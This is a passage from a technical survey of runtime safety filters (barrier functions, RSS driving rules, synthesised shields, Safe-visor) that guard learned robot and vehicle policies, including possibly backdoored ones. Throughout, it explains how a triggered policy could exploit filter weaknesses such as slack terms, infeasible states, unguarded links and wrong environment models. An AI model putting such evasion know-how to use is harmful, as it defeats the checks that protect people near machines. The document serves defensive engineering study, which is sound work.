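If the sticker appears at 2 metres and the policy keeps commanding full acceleration, the filter first intervenes about 1.83 metres from the wall, when the robot has reached 1.16 m/s. It then reduces the acceleration, so the speed peaks at about 1.28 m/s and falls as the robot creeps towards the wall without reaching it. The layer in the first section intervened only at the last possible moment, so the same robot reached 1.6 m/s before braking at full force. Hobbs and colleagues found the same difference in simulations of both kinds of layer on this model, and they attribute the filter's more conservative behaviour to the α term.

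### Why the guarantee covers any command

Suppose dh/dt ≥ −2h holds at all times. The quantity h·e^(2t) then has the derivative e^(2t)(dh/dt + 2h), which is never negative, so h·e^(2t) never decreases. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−2t).

A margin that starts positive can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time. For a general α, the guarantee follows from Nagumo's theorem, by which a system stays in a set, under mild smoothness conditions, if *h* does not decrease anywhere on the set's boundary.

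The proof concerns only the command that the actuators carry out. The policy's proposal affects which permitted command the filter selects, but not which commands are permitted. The inequality would hold throughout even if a triggered policy proposed full acceleration for an hour.

The proof also requires a permitted command in every state of the safe set. The delivery robot meets this requirement because full braking (u = −1) makes dh/dt zero, which is at least −2h whenever *h* is not negative. A function *h* is a control barrier function only if some α meets this requirement within the actuator limits.

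### Choosing α and finding h

The function α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 1 m/s and 1 metre from the wall, α(h) = 2h lets the robot keep a constant speed, α(h) = h makes it brake at 0.5 m/s², and α(h) = 4h allows full acceleration. All three settings keep the robot safe in the ideal model. A steeper α interferes less with a clean policy, but it also gives a triggered policy more freedom, so the filter must then correct it abruptly and with less room for error.

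Finding *h* is harder, though it sometimes follows from the physics of the system. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a tumbling spacecraft, whose rotational energy stays constant when its thrusters are off. A cap on that energy is a valid barrier because switching the thrusters off is always a permitted command. For machines whose equations are polynomials, engineers can search for a barrier with sum-of-squares optimisation, which takes a moderate to large amount of computation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safe set by solving a differential equation on a grid, works for a wider class of systems. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety on the Fly* that it is limited to systems with fewer than five state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint.

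### When no command satisfies the condition

The distance to the obstacle does not work as *h* for the delivery robot. With h = −x1, the derivative is dh/dt = −x2, which does not contain *u*, so the filter cannot enforce the barrier condition by changing the command.

Including speed in the barrier function fixes this particular fault. With h = −x1 − x2, the speed in m/s may not exceed the distance in metres, and with α(h) = 2h the condition becomes u ≤ 2h − x2. Up to 1 m/s there is always a permitted command, so a slow test drive would not reveal a problem. But if the robot is 3.5 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, h is 0.5, which looks safe, yet the filter requires u ≤ −2, twice what the brakes can deliver. The robot needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. Knoedler and colleagues point out that a barrier function must be negative wherever failure has become inevitable,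 and a function of distance alone may achieve this only when the actuators have no limits.

Two valid barrier functions can also conflict. Suppose the delivery robot carries hot soup, and a second constraint limits braking to 0.5 m/s² to prevent spills. At 1 m/s and 0.7 metres from the wall, the wall constraint requires u ≤ −0.6 and the soup constraint requires u ≥ −0.5, so no command satisfies both. Engineers can avoid this conflict by designing the two constraints together. If they compute the wall barrier as though 0.5 m/s² were the strongest braking available, it becomes h = −x1 − x2², and the robot starts to slow down early enough to avoid spilling the soup.

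*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural network with a barrier filter could satisfy the US military's airworthiness criteria, which were not written with either component in mind. Its safety argument for certification requires a mathematical analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all the barrier functions at once, along with evidence on disturbance limits, signal delays and corner cases. The paper states that this argument covers only the hazards that the constraints exclude.

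Designs differ widely in what the software does when the quadratic program has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for this case, even though the basic filter doesn't otherwise need one. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) switches to a fallback policy trained along with the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose filter identifies the target object from the policy's attention, uses an emergency stop. With a backdoored policy, the worst choice is to execute its original command, because that removes protection in the states where the danger is greatest.

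An attacker has a reason to look for states from which a safety filter can no longer prevent a collision. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, drove seven safety filters for humanoid robots into such states.

### Slack variables

Many designers avoid infeasibility by letting the filter break the barrier condition at a price. They add a slack variable s ≥ 0 and change the problem to

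minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² + w·s² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − s,

where the weight *w* sets the price. Because *s* can be as large as necessary, this problem always has a solution. But as Bao and colleagues explain, a smaller weight permits more violation of the safety constraint in order to stay closer to the policy's command.

Allowing slack can make the delivery robot brake too gently. At 1 m/s and 0.5 metres from the wall, *h* is zero and only full braking, at 1 m/s², is safe. A command *u* needs slack s = 2(1 + u). If the policy proposes u = 1 and the slack weight is 1, the filter brakes at only 0.6 m/s². A weight of 10 raises this to 0.95 m/s², which is still not enough.

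However, the policy's neural network could output u = 10, even though the robot cannot accelerate that hard, and this value still enters the objective. With a weight of 1, the solution is then full acceleration towards the wall, and with a weight of 10 it is braking at 0.73 m/s². The original filter, without slack, returns full braking for any proposal. A slack variable therefore lets the policy influence how much safety the filter gives up, so designers who keep it should at least clamp the policy's command to the actuator range before it reaches the filter.

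A better repair solves two problems in sequence. The projected safe set algorithm, one of the methods Bao and colleagues describe, first finds the smallest slack that makes the constraints solvable, ignoring the policy's command. It then fixes that slack and finds the command nearest the policy's that meets the constraints. In the example the smallest slack is zero, so the robot brakes fully whatever the policy proposes.

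### Backup barrier functions and predictive filters

When nobody can write down a valid *h*, a filter can construct one by simulating a backup manoeuvre, as some Simplex layers do to test a state. If the delivery robot brakes at full force, it stops at x1 + x2²/2. It is safe if this point is at or below zero, which is the same condition as before, −2x1 − x2² ≥ 0. The same method works for machines with no known formula for *h*.

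Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach. In each cycle, the software simulates the manoeuvre and calculates how a small change in the current state would alter every later point of the trajectory. It then applies a barrier condition at each simulated point, to keep the whole manoeuvre within the constraints, and another at the final point, which must lie in a small set known to be safe. If the backup respects the actuator limits, following it is always a permitted command, which avoids the problem of an *h* that demands more braking than the brakes can provide. The policy's commands pass unchanged unless they would violate these conditions, in which case the filter blends in only as much of the backup's behaviour as the conditions require.

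Knoedler and colleagues remove the need for a known final set. They define the barrier's value at a state as the worst constraint violation along the trajectory of a chosen policy, which need not be good at avoiding obstacles. This value gives a valid barrier function for any policy, although a poor policy yields a small safe set. In a finite simulation, the result holds if the worst moment always falls within the simulated time. Braking to a stop meets this condition if the simulation runs until the vehicle stands still.

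Knoedler and colleagues also identify an error that is easy to make. The simulation produces the trajectory as separate points, and the obvious method takes the worst of them. The filter uses the gradient of this value, which should be [1, x2] for the delivery robot. Taking the maximum over points instead gives [1, t*], where t* is the time of the worst point. With points half a second apart, t* is 1.0 s at both 0.8 m/s and 1.2 m/s. At the edge of the safe set, the filter therefore brakes at 0.8 m/s² at the lower speed, when it needs 1 m/s². At the higher speed it requires 1.2 m/s², which is more than the robot can achieve. Their solution is to fit a smooth curve through the points and take the maximum of the curve, which reduces the error considerably.

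A predictive safety filter searches for a safe sequence of commands in every cycle instead of relying on one fixed backup. It might find a safe swerve where braking would fail, so it can leave the policy more freedom. However, its optimisation problem is larger and may be non-convex, in which case a solver may miss solutions that exist. Knoedler and colleagues say that the computing time typically grows with the cube of the prediction length. In a barrier filter, the quadratic program stays the same size however far ahead the simulation runs. If a predictive filter finds no new plan, it can follow the last safe one, as Black-Box Simplex does.

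### Model error and robust margins

A slight slope can make the filter fail, as wet leaves did with the delivery robot's safety layer in the first section. If the pavement runs downhill at about 1.5 degrees, gravity adds 0.25 m/s² to every acceleration. A robot that brakes fully from 1 m/s when it is 0.5 metres from the wall then slows at only 0.75 m/s² and hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

A robust barrier function includes the disturbance *w* in the model, here as dx2/dt = u + w with |w| ≤ 0.25, and requires the barrier condition to hold for every possible *w*. Because *w* enters linearly, the filter only has to check its extreme values. The old *h* no longer works because the condition at the edge would become u ≤ −1.25, which is more than the robot's maximum braking. The safe set has to shrink to the states from which the robot can stop with 0.75 m/s² of braking, given by h = −1.5x1 − x2² ≥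 0. The filter now brakes at 0.5 m/s² at a distance of 1 metre, where it previously allowed constant speed, and applies full braking from 0.67 metres.

These margins are often larger than necessary. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, explain that many robust filters add a single upper bound on the effect of the uncertainty, and so certify only some of the states that are safe. They treat the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance that acts after seeing the command, and they use reinforcement learning to estimate how safe each combination of state, command and disturbance is. The filter can then be learned from a simulator, without equations for the machine. In 50 trials with a simulated four-legged robot, under disturbances trained to make it fail, the filter kept the robot safe every time, compared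 with 38% of trials for a switching filter and 16% for the unfiltered policy. The proof applies to the exact solution of the game, which a neural network only approximates, so the evidence that the filter works on a machine this complex comes from the 50 trials.

So and colleagues assume a limit on the disturbance's total effort over time, instead of a worst-case bound at each moment. A bound at each moment allows for a full-strength push that lasts forever, which makes a filter too cautious when real disturbances are short gusts. Their filter estimates the smallest total effort that could cause a failure if the fallback policy were in control, and it restricts the task policy as this estimate approaches a set budget. In simulation, the filter was as safe as the safest worst-case filters they tested and intervened less. The assumption suits gusts better than slopes, because the steady push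 of a slope eventually uses up any fixed budget. Here, too, the guarantee holds for the exact value and not for the learned estimate.

### Time steps

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a computer sets a command and holds it until the next cycle. At 1 m/s and 1 metre from the wall, the delivery robot's filter permits constant speed. If the next check comes 0.6 seconds later, the robot is 0.4 metres from the wall and needs 0.5 metres to stop. It hits the wall at 0.45 m/s, although the filter enforced its condition correctly at every check.

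When the filter permits constant speed, holding that command for a time *T* multiplies the margin by 1 − 2*T*, which is positive only if *T* is below half a second. If α(h) = kh, the factor is 1 − k*T*, so a steep α needs a fast control loop, even though it seemed harmless in the ideal model.

Applying the condition to the state at the next check fixes this. Oh and colleagues show that the continuous condition corresponds to h(next state) ≥ β(h(current state)), where α and the step length determine β. For α(h) = 2h and a step of 0.6 seconds, β(h) is about 0.30h. Under this condition, at 1 metre from the wall, the robot must brake at 0.35 m/s² instead of holding its speed, and it still has a positive margin at the next check. But that margin is generally not linear in the command, so the filter may have to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program.

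### Filters on vision-language-action policies

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began adding barrier filters to vision-language-action policies. This is harder than filtering commands near a wall at a known distance, because the policy works from camera images and the filter needs the geometry of the scene.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object, depth cameras measure its surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's end effector, the hand at the end of the arm. The barrier function *h* is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and α(h) is 10h. The quadratic program runs 20 times a second and adds only 0.36 milliseconds to each cycle.

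To test the filter, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. They used two obstacle positions per task and ran 50 episodes for each, for a total of 1,600. Without a filter, the publicly available policy π0.5 collided in 82.9% of episodes and completed the task in 57.8%. With the AEGIS filter, it collided in 31.1% and completed the task in 67.5%. Completion rose because knocked-over obstacles had often hidden or blocked the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter can push the arm into positions that were absent from the policy's training, and the policy may then fail to recover.

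AEGIS still had a collision rate of 31%, even though its theorem guarantees that the end effector will not collide. The theorem assumes that the software identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors in this perception step. Others happened because the filter doesn't constrain the rest of the arm.

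*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the filter to more of the arm. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to a single quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. Every fifth control step, the software measures how far the hazard has moved in the camera image and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match. Agarwal ran this filter, AEGIS and the unfiltered policy on the same episodes in two tests. The static test used all of SafeLIBERO, and the other used six conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard. An episode counts as a collision if the hazard shifts by more than 1 millimetre in total, even if the arm never touches it directly.

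| | Collisions, static | Task success, static | Collisions, moving | Task success, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 83.4% | 60.0% | 65.6% | 62.9% |
| AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 35.7% | 62.6% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.0% | 60.3% | 27.3% | 61.4% |

With the same perception and controller, extending the filter from the end effector alone to all five of the arm's ellipsoids reduced the static collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. The remaining collisions were also milder, as the median displacement of the hazard fell from 148 millimetres without a filter to 33 millimetres with one. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. It finished the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without, but 16 episodes are too few to establish a difference in success.

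When Agarwal gave the multi-link filter the exact shape and motion of the hazard in simulation, 14.4% of episodes still ended in a collision, so perception errors don't account for all of the remaining collisions. The filter's model of how the links move is approximate, commands stay fixed between control steps, and part of the arm has no ellipsoid. For these reasons, Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee. The software also executes the policy's original command when the quadratic program has no solution. That may do little harm with an ordinary policy, which isn't trained to seek out such states.

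A filter can also act while the policy is still generating its command. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies constraints inside the action decoder, the part of the network that produces the movements. Averaged over the eight SafeLIBERO scenarios that involve picking out particular objects, 84% of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 75% for AEGIS, and task success was 86% compared with 80%. Episodes took about 306 steps on average instead of 201. Results varied widely between scenarios, with a collision-free rate of 100% in one where AEGIS reached 32%, and 46% in another where AEGIS reached 78%. If the policy comes from an untrusted source, the drawback is that the constraint operates inside the component that the attacker may have altered.

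Neither Hu and colleagues nor Agarwal tested a filter on a backdoored policy, and English and colleagues and Park and colleagues also used the ordinary π0.5 for their SafeLIBERO results. An unfiltered policy that collides in more than 80% of episodes is a demanding test, and the barrier condition treats an unsafe command the same way whether or not a trigger caused it. But the collision rates may not hold for a backdoored policy. π0.5 hits obstacles because they are close to its path, and AEGIS protects only the one object that the vision-language model judged most likely to be in the way. A triggered policy could swing the arm at a different object, strike something with the unguarded elbow, or propose commands that leave the quadratic program without a solution. A useful experiment would be to plant such behaviour in a policy and count the collisions separately for guarded and unguarded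 objects, along with the control steps in which the filter found no safe command.

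## Checking commands against written rules: motion limits, driving rules and synthesised shields

A barrier filter needs a function that measures how safe each state is, and such a function is often hard to find. Many hazards are easier to state as rules. For example, a delivery robot must not exceed walking pace, a car must be able to stop if the car ahead brakes, and a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. A safety layer can test the policy's commands against such rules. The rules range from limits on a single number to logical formulas from which software works out in advance which actions to allow in every situation.

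### Limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and location

Robots and vehicles commonly have fixed limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A workspace limit keeps a robot arm's hand inside a box, and a geofence keeps a vehicle or drone inside an area of the map. These checks take a few lines of code and need almost no information about the surroundings, so engineers can review every line and run the code close to the motors.

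Such limits mainly reduce the severity of accidents caused by a triggered policy. Suppose the delivery robot weighs 50 kg and is limited to 1.5 m/s. If a triggered policy steers it into a pedestrian, its kinetic energy is at most 56 joules, compared with 400 joules at 4 m/s. The limit doesn't prevent the collision, because driving towards a person at 1.5 m/s satisfies it, as do many other harmful motions.

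Even these checks go wrong when designers apply them one at a time. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.4 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s², with a jerk limit of 2 m/s³. If the safety layer starts reducing the acceleration at once, the acceleration still takes half a second to reach zero. In that time the robot gains another 0.25 m/s and breaks the speed limit. The check therefore has to compare v + a²/(2j) with the speed limit, where *j* is the largest permitted jerk. The jerk limit also delays braking. From 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.13 metres to stop if full braking starts immediately, and 1.49 metres if the braking force has to build up at 2 m/s³. Designers may therefore exempt emergency braking from the jerk limit.

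A workspace check must also account for stopping distance. A hand that moves at 0.5 m/s and can slow down at 2 m/s² needs about 6 centimetres to stop. A layer that checks only the current position would react after the hand had left the allowed workspace.

When a command exceeds a limit, the layer must also choose what to execute instead. Suppose the policy commands the hand to move at 0.4 m/s forwards and 0.1 m/s to the left, and the limit is 0.2 m/s in each direction. Capping each component separately gives 0.2 and 0.1 m/s, which changes the direction from 14 to 27 degrees left of straight ahead. The hand then follows a path that the policy did not command and the layer did not check. Halving both components slows the hand but keeps its direction.

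### Checking a planned path

Many driving policies output a trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds, instead of a single command. A safety layer can draw the vehicle's outline at each position and check whether the vehicle stays on the road, obeys the mapped speed limit, and avoids the places where detected objects will be at that time.

The layer has to check the whole area that the car sweeps through, including the space between planned positions. At 20 m/s, positions half a second apart are 10 metres apart. A car 4.5 metres long therefore leaves a gap of 5.5 metres between one outline and the next, and checking only the outlines would miss a pedestrian in that gap. The layer also has to consider what happens after the last position, because a three-second plan can be free of collisions and still end with the car travelling at 20 m/s, one metre behind a parked lorry. Black-Box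 Simplex requires every accepted plan to end in a state that is safe forever, such as standing still.

Moving objects are harder to handle, because the layer needs a prediction of where they will go. If it takes this prediction from the policy, an attacker controls both the plan and the prediction used to check it. If it assumes that other drivers may do anything, hardly any plan in traffic will pass. A useful rule must therefore specify which behaviour of other drivers a car should prepare for.

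### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed such a rule. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars on all sides. The car cannot rule out a collision, because any of its neighbours could swerve into it. A standard that forbade such situations would keep the car off the road. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead gives a mathematical definition of the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care towards others. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

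They also argue that test driving cannot establish safety. To show that a car causes fewer than one fatality in a billion hours, a developer would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after changing a line of the planning code. A backdoor strengthens the argument, because 30 billion miles of driving would not reveal it if the trigger never appeared on the road.

RSS formalises five rules of ordinary driving. A car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where it cannot see far, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

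The first rule leads to a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as *b*_max. The rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ, then brakes at *b*_min or harder until it stops. If the rear car travels at *v*_r and the front car at *v*_f, the gap must be at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

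or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Before braking, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the required gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², its braking distance falls to 28.9 metres and the gap to 14.3 metres.

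| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at up to 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s², front car at up to 8 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| As in the second row, with a response time of 0.1 s | 2.8 m |
| As in the first row, but the front car could stop instantly | 68.2 m |

The last row treats the car in front as a stationary obstacle. With *v*_f = 0, the formula gives the same switching distance as the Simplex braking example, with the response time in place of the decision period. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic cannot flow normally under this assumption, and they want regulators to set the parameters. Shortening the gap makes journeys faster but relies on more optimistic assumptions about the brakes. If the rear car keeps a gap of 14.3 metres but brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it hits the front car about two seconds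 after the front car starts to brake, at a relative speed of about 11.5 m/s.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap becomes too small, and the rear car must then carry out a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must not move off while the situation is still dangerous. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. Just before a situation becomes dangerous, the gap is safe, so the definition of a safe gap guarantees that the proper response avoids a collision. The response ends when the gap is safe or the car has stopped, and the next dangerous situation also begins from a safe gap. The proof assumes that the front car neither brakes harder than *b*_max nor drives backwards.

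In traffic, the layer calculates the highest acceleration the rule permits for each nearby car and applies the lowest of these values. This works because the rule only sets upper limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would also make a car speed up when another approached fast from behind. A car between two others might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time, like the delivery robot whose wall and soup constraints allowed no command.

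A second formula gives the safe distance between cars approaching each other head-on, which matters if a triggered policy steers into the oncoming lane. It assumes that each car responds and then brakes to a stop, and it requires the car on the wrong side to brake harder. If both travel at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car on the correct side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 107 metres.

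RSS does not depend on how the driving policy works, so it suits an untrusted policy. But its proof assumes that the car accelerates at no more than *a* during the response time, and a triggered policy cannot be relied on to stay within that limit. If the car can accelerate at 6 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², the first gap in the table should be 51.9 metres, so the 43.2 metres is valid only if a simple acceleration limit is enforced outside the policy. The response time must also include the safety layer's own delays, as the decision period does in Simplex. The longitudinal rule makes the rear car responsible for the gap, so a triggered policy that brakes hard on an empty motorway does not violate the rule.

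*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the longitudinal part of RSS is collision-free and optimal, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper also translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the safety proof, and derives monitors that measure whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes. The proof shows that safety follows from the model's assumptions, but it cannot establish whether a real car achieves the minimum braking rate *b*_min on a given road.

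### Rules about sequences of events

Some rules concern the order or duration of events, so a single command or state is not enough to determine whether the machine complies. Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic. Its operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(¬collision) forbids a collision at every step. The rule that a valve, once closed, must stay closed for at least three steps becomes G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)). Software can translate these formulas into a monitor, a small state machine that reads events one by one and stores whatever the rule depends on.

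A monitor on its own may raise the alarm too late. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) use a monitor that reports a violation once it has detected a bad prefix, a sequence of events after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. But a machine's momentum may make the violation certain before then. Their safety layer therefore simulates the machine and the monitor together under the policy's planned commands. If the commands lead back to states from which a backup controller can satisfy the rule forever, the policy keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over. This lets the policy leave the region that engineers verified in advance, but only when the simulation finds a way back.

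This depends on the policy proposing a good sequence, which a triggered policy may not do. The other option is to calculate the permitted actions for every situation before the machine goes into service.

### Shields from a safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield for a learned policy by solving a two-player game. The system chooses actions, and the environment, which can do anything that a model of it allows, tries to make the system break the specification. The states from which the system can always win form the winning region, which serves as the safe set. The shield permits an action only if the system stays in this region whatever the environment does.

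A cart in front of a wall shows how the calculation works. The cart is *d* cells from the wall and moves at *v* cells per step. In each step, the policy can lower the speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, up to a maximum of 3. The new speed applies before the cart moves, so each step reduces *d* by the new speed. The cart crashes if *d* falls below zero.

A one-step check permits every action that doesn't cause an immediate crash. At d = 2 and v = 1, it lets the policy accelerate to v = 2, because the cart moves two cells to d = 0 without hitting the wall. Even if the cart then brakes, it moves one more cell and hits the wall.

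The shield avoids this by working backwards from the crash. In the first round, the software marks the states in which every action leads to an immediate crash, which are d = 0 at speed 2 or 3 and d = 1 at speed 3. In the second round, it adds the states in which every action leads to a crash or to a marked state. The only new one is d = 2 at speed 3, where braking leads to d = 0 at speed 2 and anything else causes an immediate crash. A third round finds no new states, so the unmarked states are the winning region. Accelerating from d = 2 at speed 1 leads to a marked state, so the shield blocks it but still lets the policy keep its speed or brake.

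Now suppose the floor is sometimes slippery, so a moving cart may slide one extra cell in any step. The environment determines whether the cart slides, so the shield must allow for a slide at every step. The table gives the highest new speed each method permits, provided the cart can reach it in one step.

| Distance d | One-step check | Shield, dry floor | Shield, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
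| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Looking two steps ahead would not be enough either. On the dry floor, a cart at d = 5 with a speed of 2 can accelerate to 3 and then brake, reaching d = 0 after two steps without a crash. It still has a speed of 2, so it crashes in the third step. A check with a fixed horizon has to look as many steps ahead as the machine needs to stop. The backward calculation continues until nothing changes, so the horizon doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

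Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield prevents the policy from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring a tank at 93 litres to 99. The software derived this limit from the rules and the flow rates in less than a second, by solving a game with 602 states.

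They also built shields for a robot on a grid with a moving opponent and for a simulated car that must not hit walls. Building them took 0.6 seconds and 2 seconds respectively. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The policy received only the screen image, but the shield took its inputs from the simulator's internal state, so a trigger on the screen could have changed the policy's action without misleading the shield.

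### Placing the shield and trusting its model

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for a shield. A pre-emptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the policy and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Only the post-posed shield is adequate for a policy that may contain a backdoor, because nothing forces a backdoored policy to choose from the list. It also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

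When the shield rejects an action, it can substitute any safe action or take the first safe one from a ranking supplied by the policy. The ranking preserves more of a clean policy's intended behaviour, but it also lets a triggered policy choose among the safe actions, which gives an attacker somewhat more control than a fixed substitute would.

A policy that trains behind a post-posed shield and receives the ordinary reward after a correction never learns to avoid the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield must then stay in place permanently. A clean policy trained this way may therefore propose unsafe actions routinely, so a high rate of corrections is not a sign of a backdoor.

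A shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model and the events so far, a property Alshiekh and colleagues call minimal interference. A vague model therefore makes the shield block more actions. A wrong model is worse. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won by the system, because the designers promise nothing for that case, and the resulting shield permits every action from then on. If the cart's floor ever let it slide two cells, the shield for the slippery floor would stop restricting the policy just as the danger increased. Engineers should therefore treat such an event as a fault and hand control to a backup controller.

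The size of the game limits what engineers can model. A seven-joint arm has fourteen state variables, and with ten values for each, the game would have 10¹⁴ states before adding any rules. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by modelling only what the rule depends on. This works well for a water level but less well for an arm, because any of its links could hit something.

More recent shields adjust their model during operation. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) deals with properties that the machine cannot measure directly, such as friction. The software predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and updates the weights from the latest movements. It then uses conformal prediction to add a safety margin based on its recent prediction errors. With 99 past errors and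 a permitted failure rate of 5%, for example, the margin would be the 95th smallest error.

The basic method assumes that the next error comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version because conditions change, but a sudden triggered manoeuvre could still take the machine into states where recent errors predict the next one poorly. Their analysis bounds the average rate of violations over a long run, so one violation could still occur at a moment the attacker chooses. The shield also samples its candidate actions from the policy. If the trigger makes all of them unsafe, filtering cannot produce a safe one, so a defender would need to add a separate fallback.

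### Safe-visor and a budget for risk

A shield of the kind that Alshiekh and colleagues compute requires an environment whose worst behaviour has a bound. Many models of wind, traffic or temperature use Gaussian noise, which can in principle take any value. No state is then certain to remain safe, and a shield that demanded certainty would have to reject everything. The Safe-visor architecture instead sets a maximum probability, ρ, that the system reaches an unsafe state within a fixed period. (RSS uses the same letter for its response time.)

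Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, build it from two components. The Safety Advisor is a backup controller that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Engineers compute it by dividing the states into small cells and working backwards from the end of the period. If V₀ is 1 for unsafe cells and 0 for the others, then with one more step to go, the probability for a safe cell *x* is

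V_{n+1}(x) = min over u of Σ_y V_n(y)·P(y | x, u),

where P(y | x, u) is the probability of moving from *x* to *y* under command *u*. Unsafe cells keep the value 1.

The Supervisor checks the policy's commands against the budget. Let r₁ to r_k be the probabilities, calculated at the time, that each earlier step would end in an unsafe state. Let *q* be the probability of a violation by the end of the period if the machine executes the policy's command now and follows the Advisor afterwards. The Supervisor accepts the command only if

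(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_k)(1 − q) ≥ 1 − ρ.

Suppose ρ is 1% and three earlier steps each carried a risk of 0.2%. Multiplying (1 − risk) over those steps gives 0.994. A new command with q = 0.3% lowers the product to 0.991, and the Supervisor accepts it. A command with q = 0.5% would lower it to 0.989, so the Supervisor sends the Advisor's command to the actuators instead. The earlier risks count even though nothing went wrong, so a triggered policy cannot repeatedly take a 0.9% risk. Zhong and colleagues prove that the total probability of a violation stays below ρ in the model, whichever commands the policy proposes.

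They tested this in two simulations, each run a million times. In the first, a heater must keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, with a check every nine minutes. The unverified controller never turns the heater on, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a triggered policy. An unheated room at 20 °C cools by about 0.46 °C in one step, with random variation of 0.2 °C. The chance of falling below 19 °C in that step is about 0.4%, more than a third of the total 1% risk budget. At 20.8 °C, leaving the heater off carries almost no immediate risk.

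In the second simulation, a traffic light controls entry to a road where the density of cars must stay below 20 for more than 13 hours. The controller switches the light between red and green at every step.

| | Room heating | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted probability of a violation, ρ | 1% | 0.05% |
| Runs that stayed safe, unverified controller alone | 0% | 0% |
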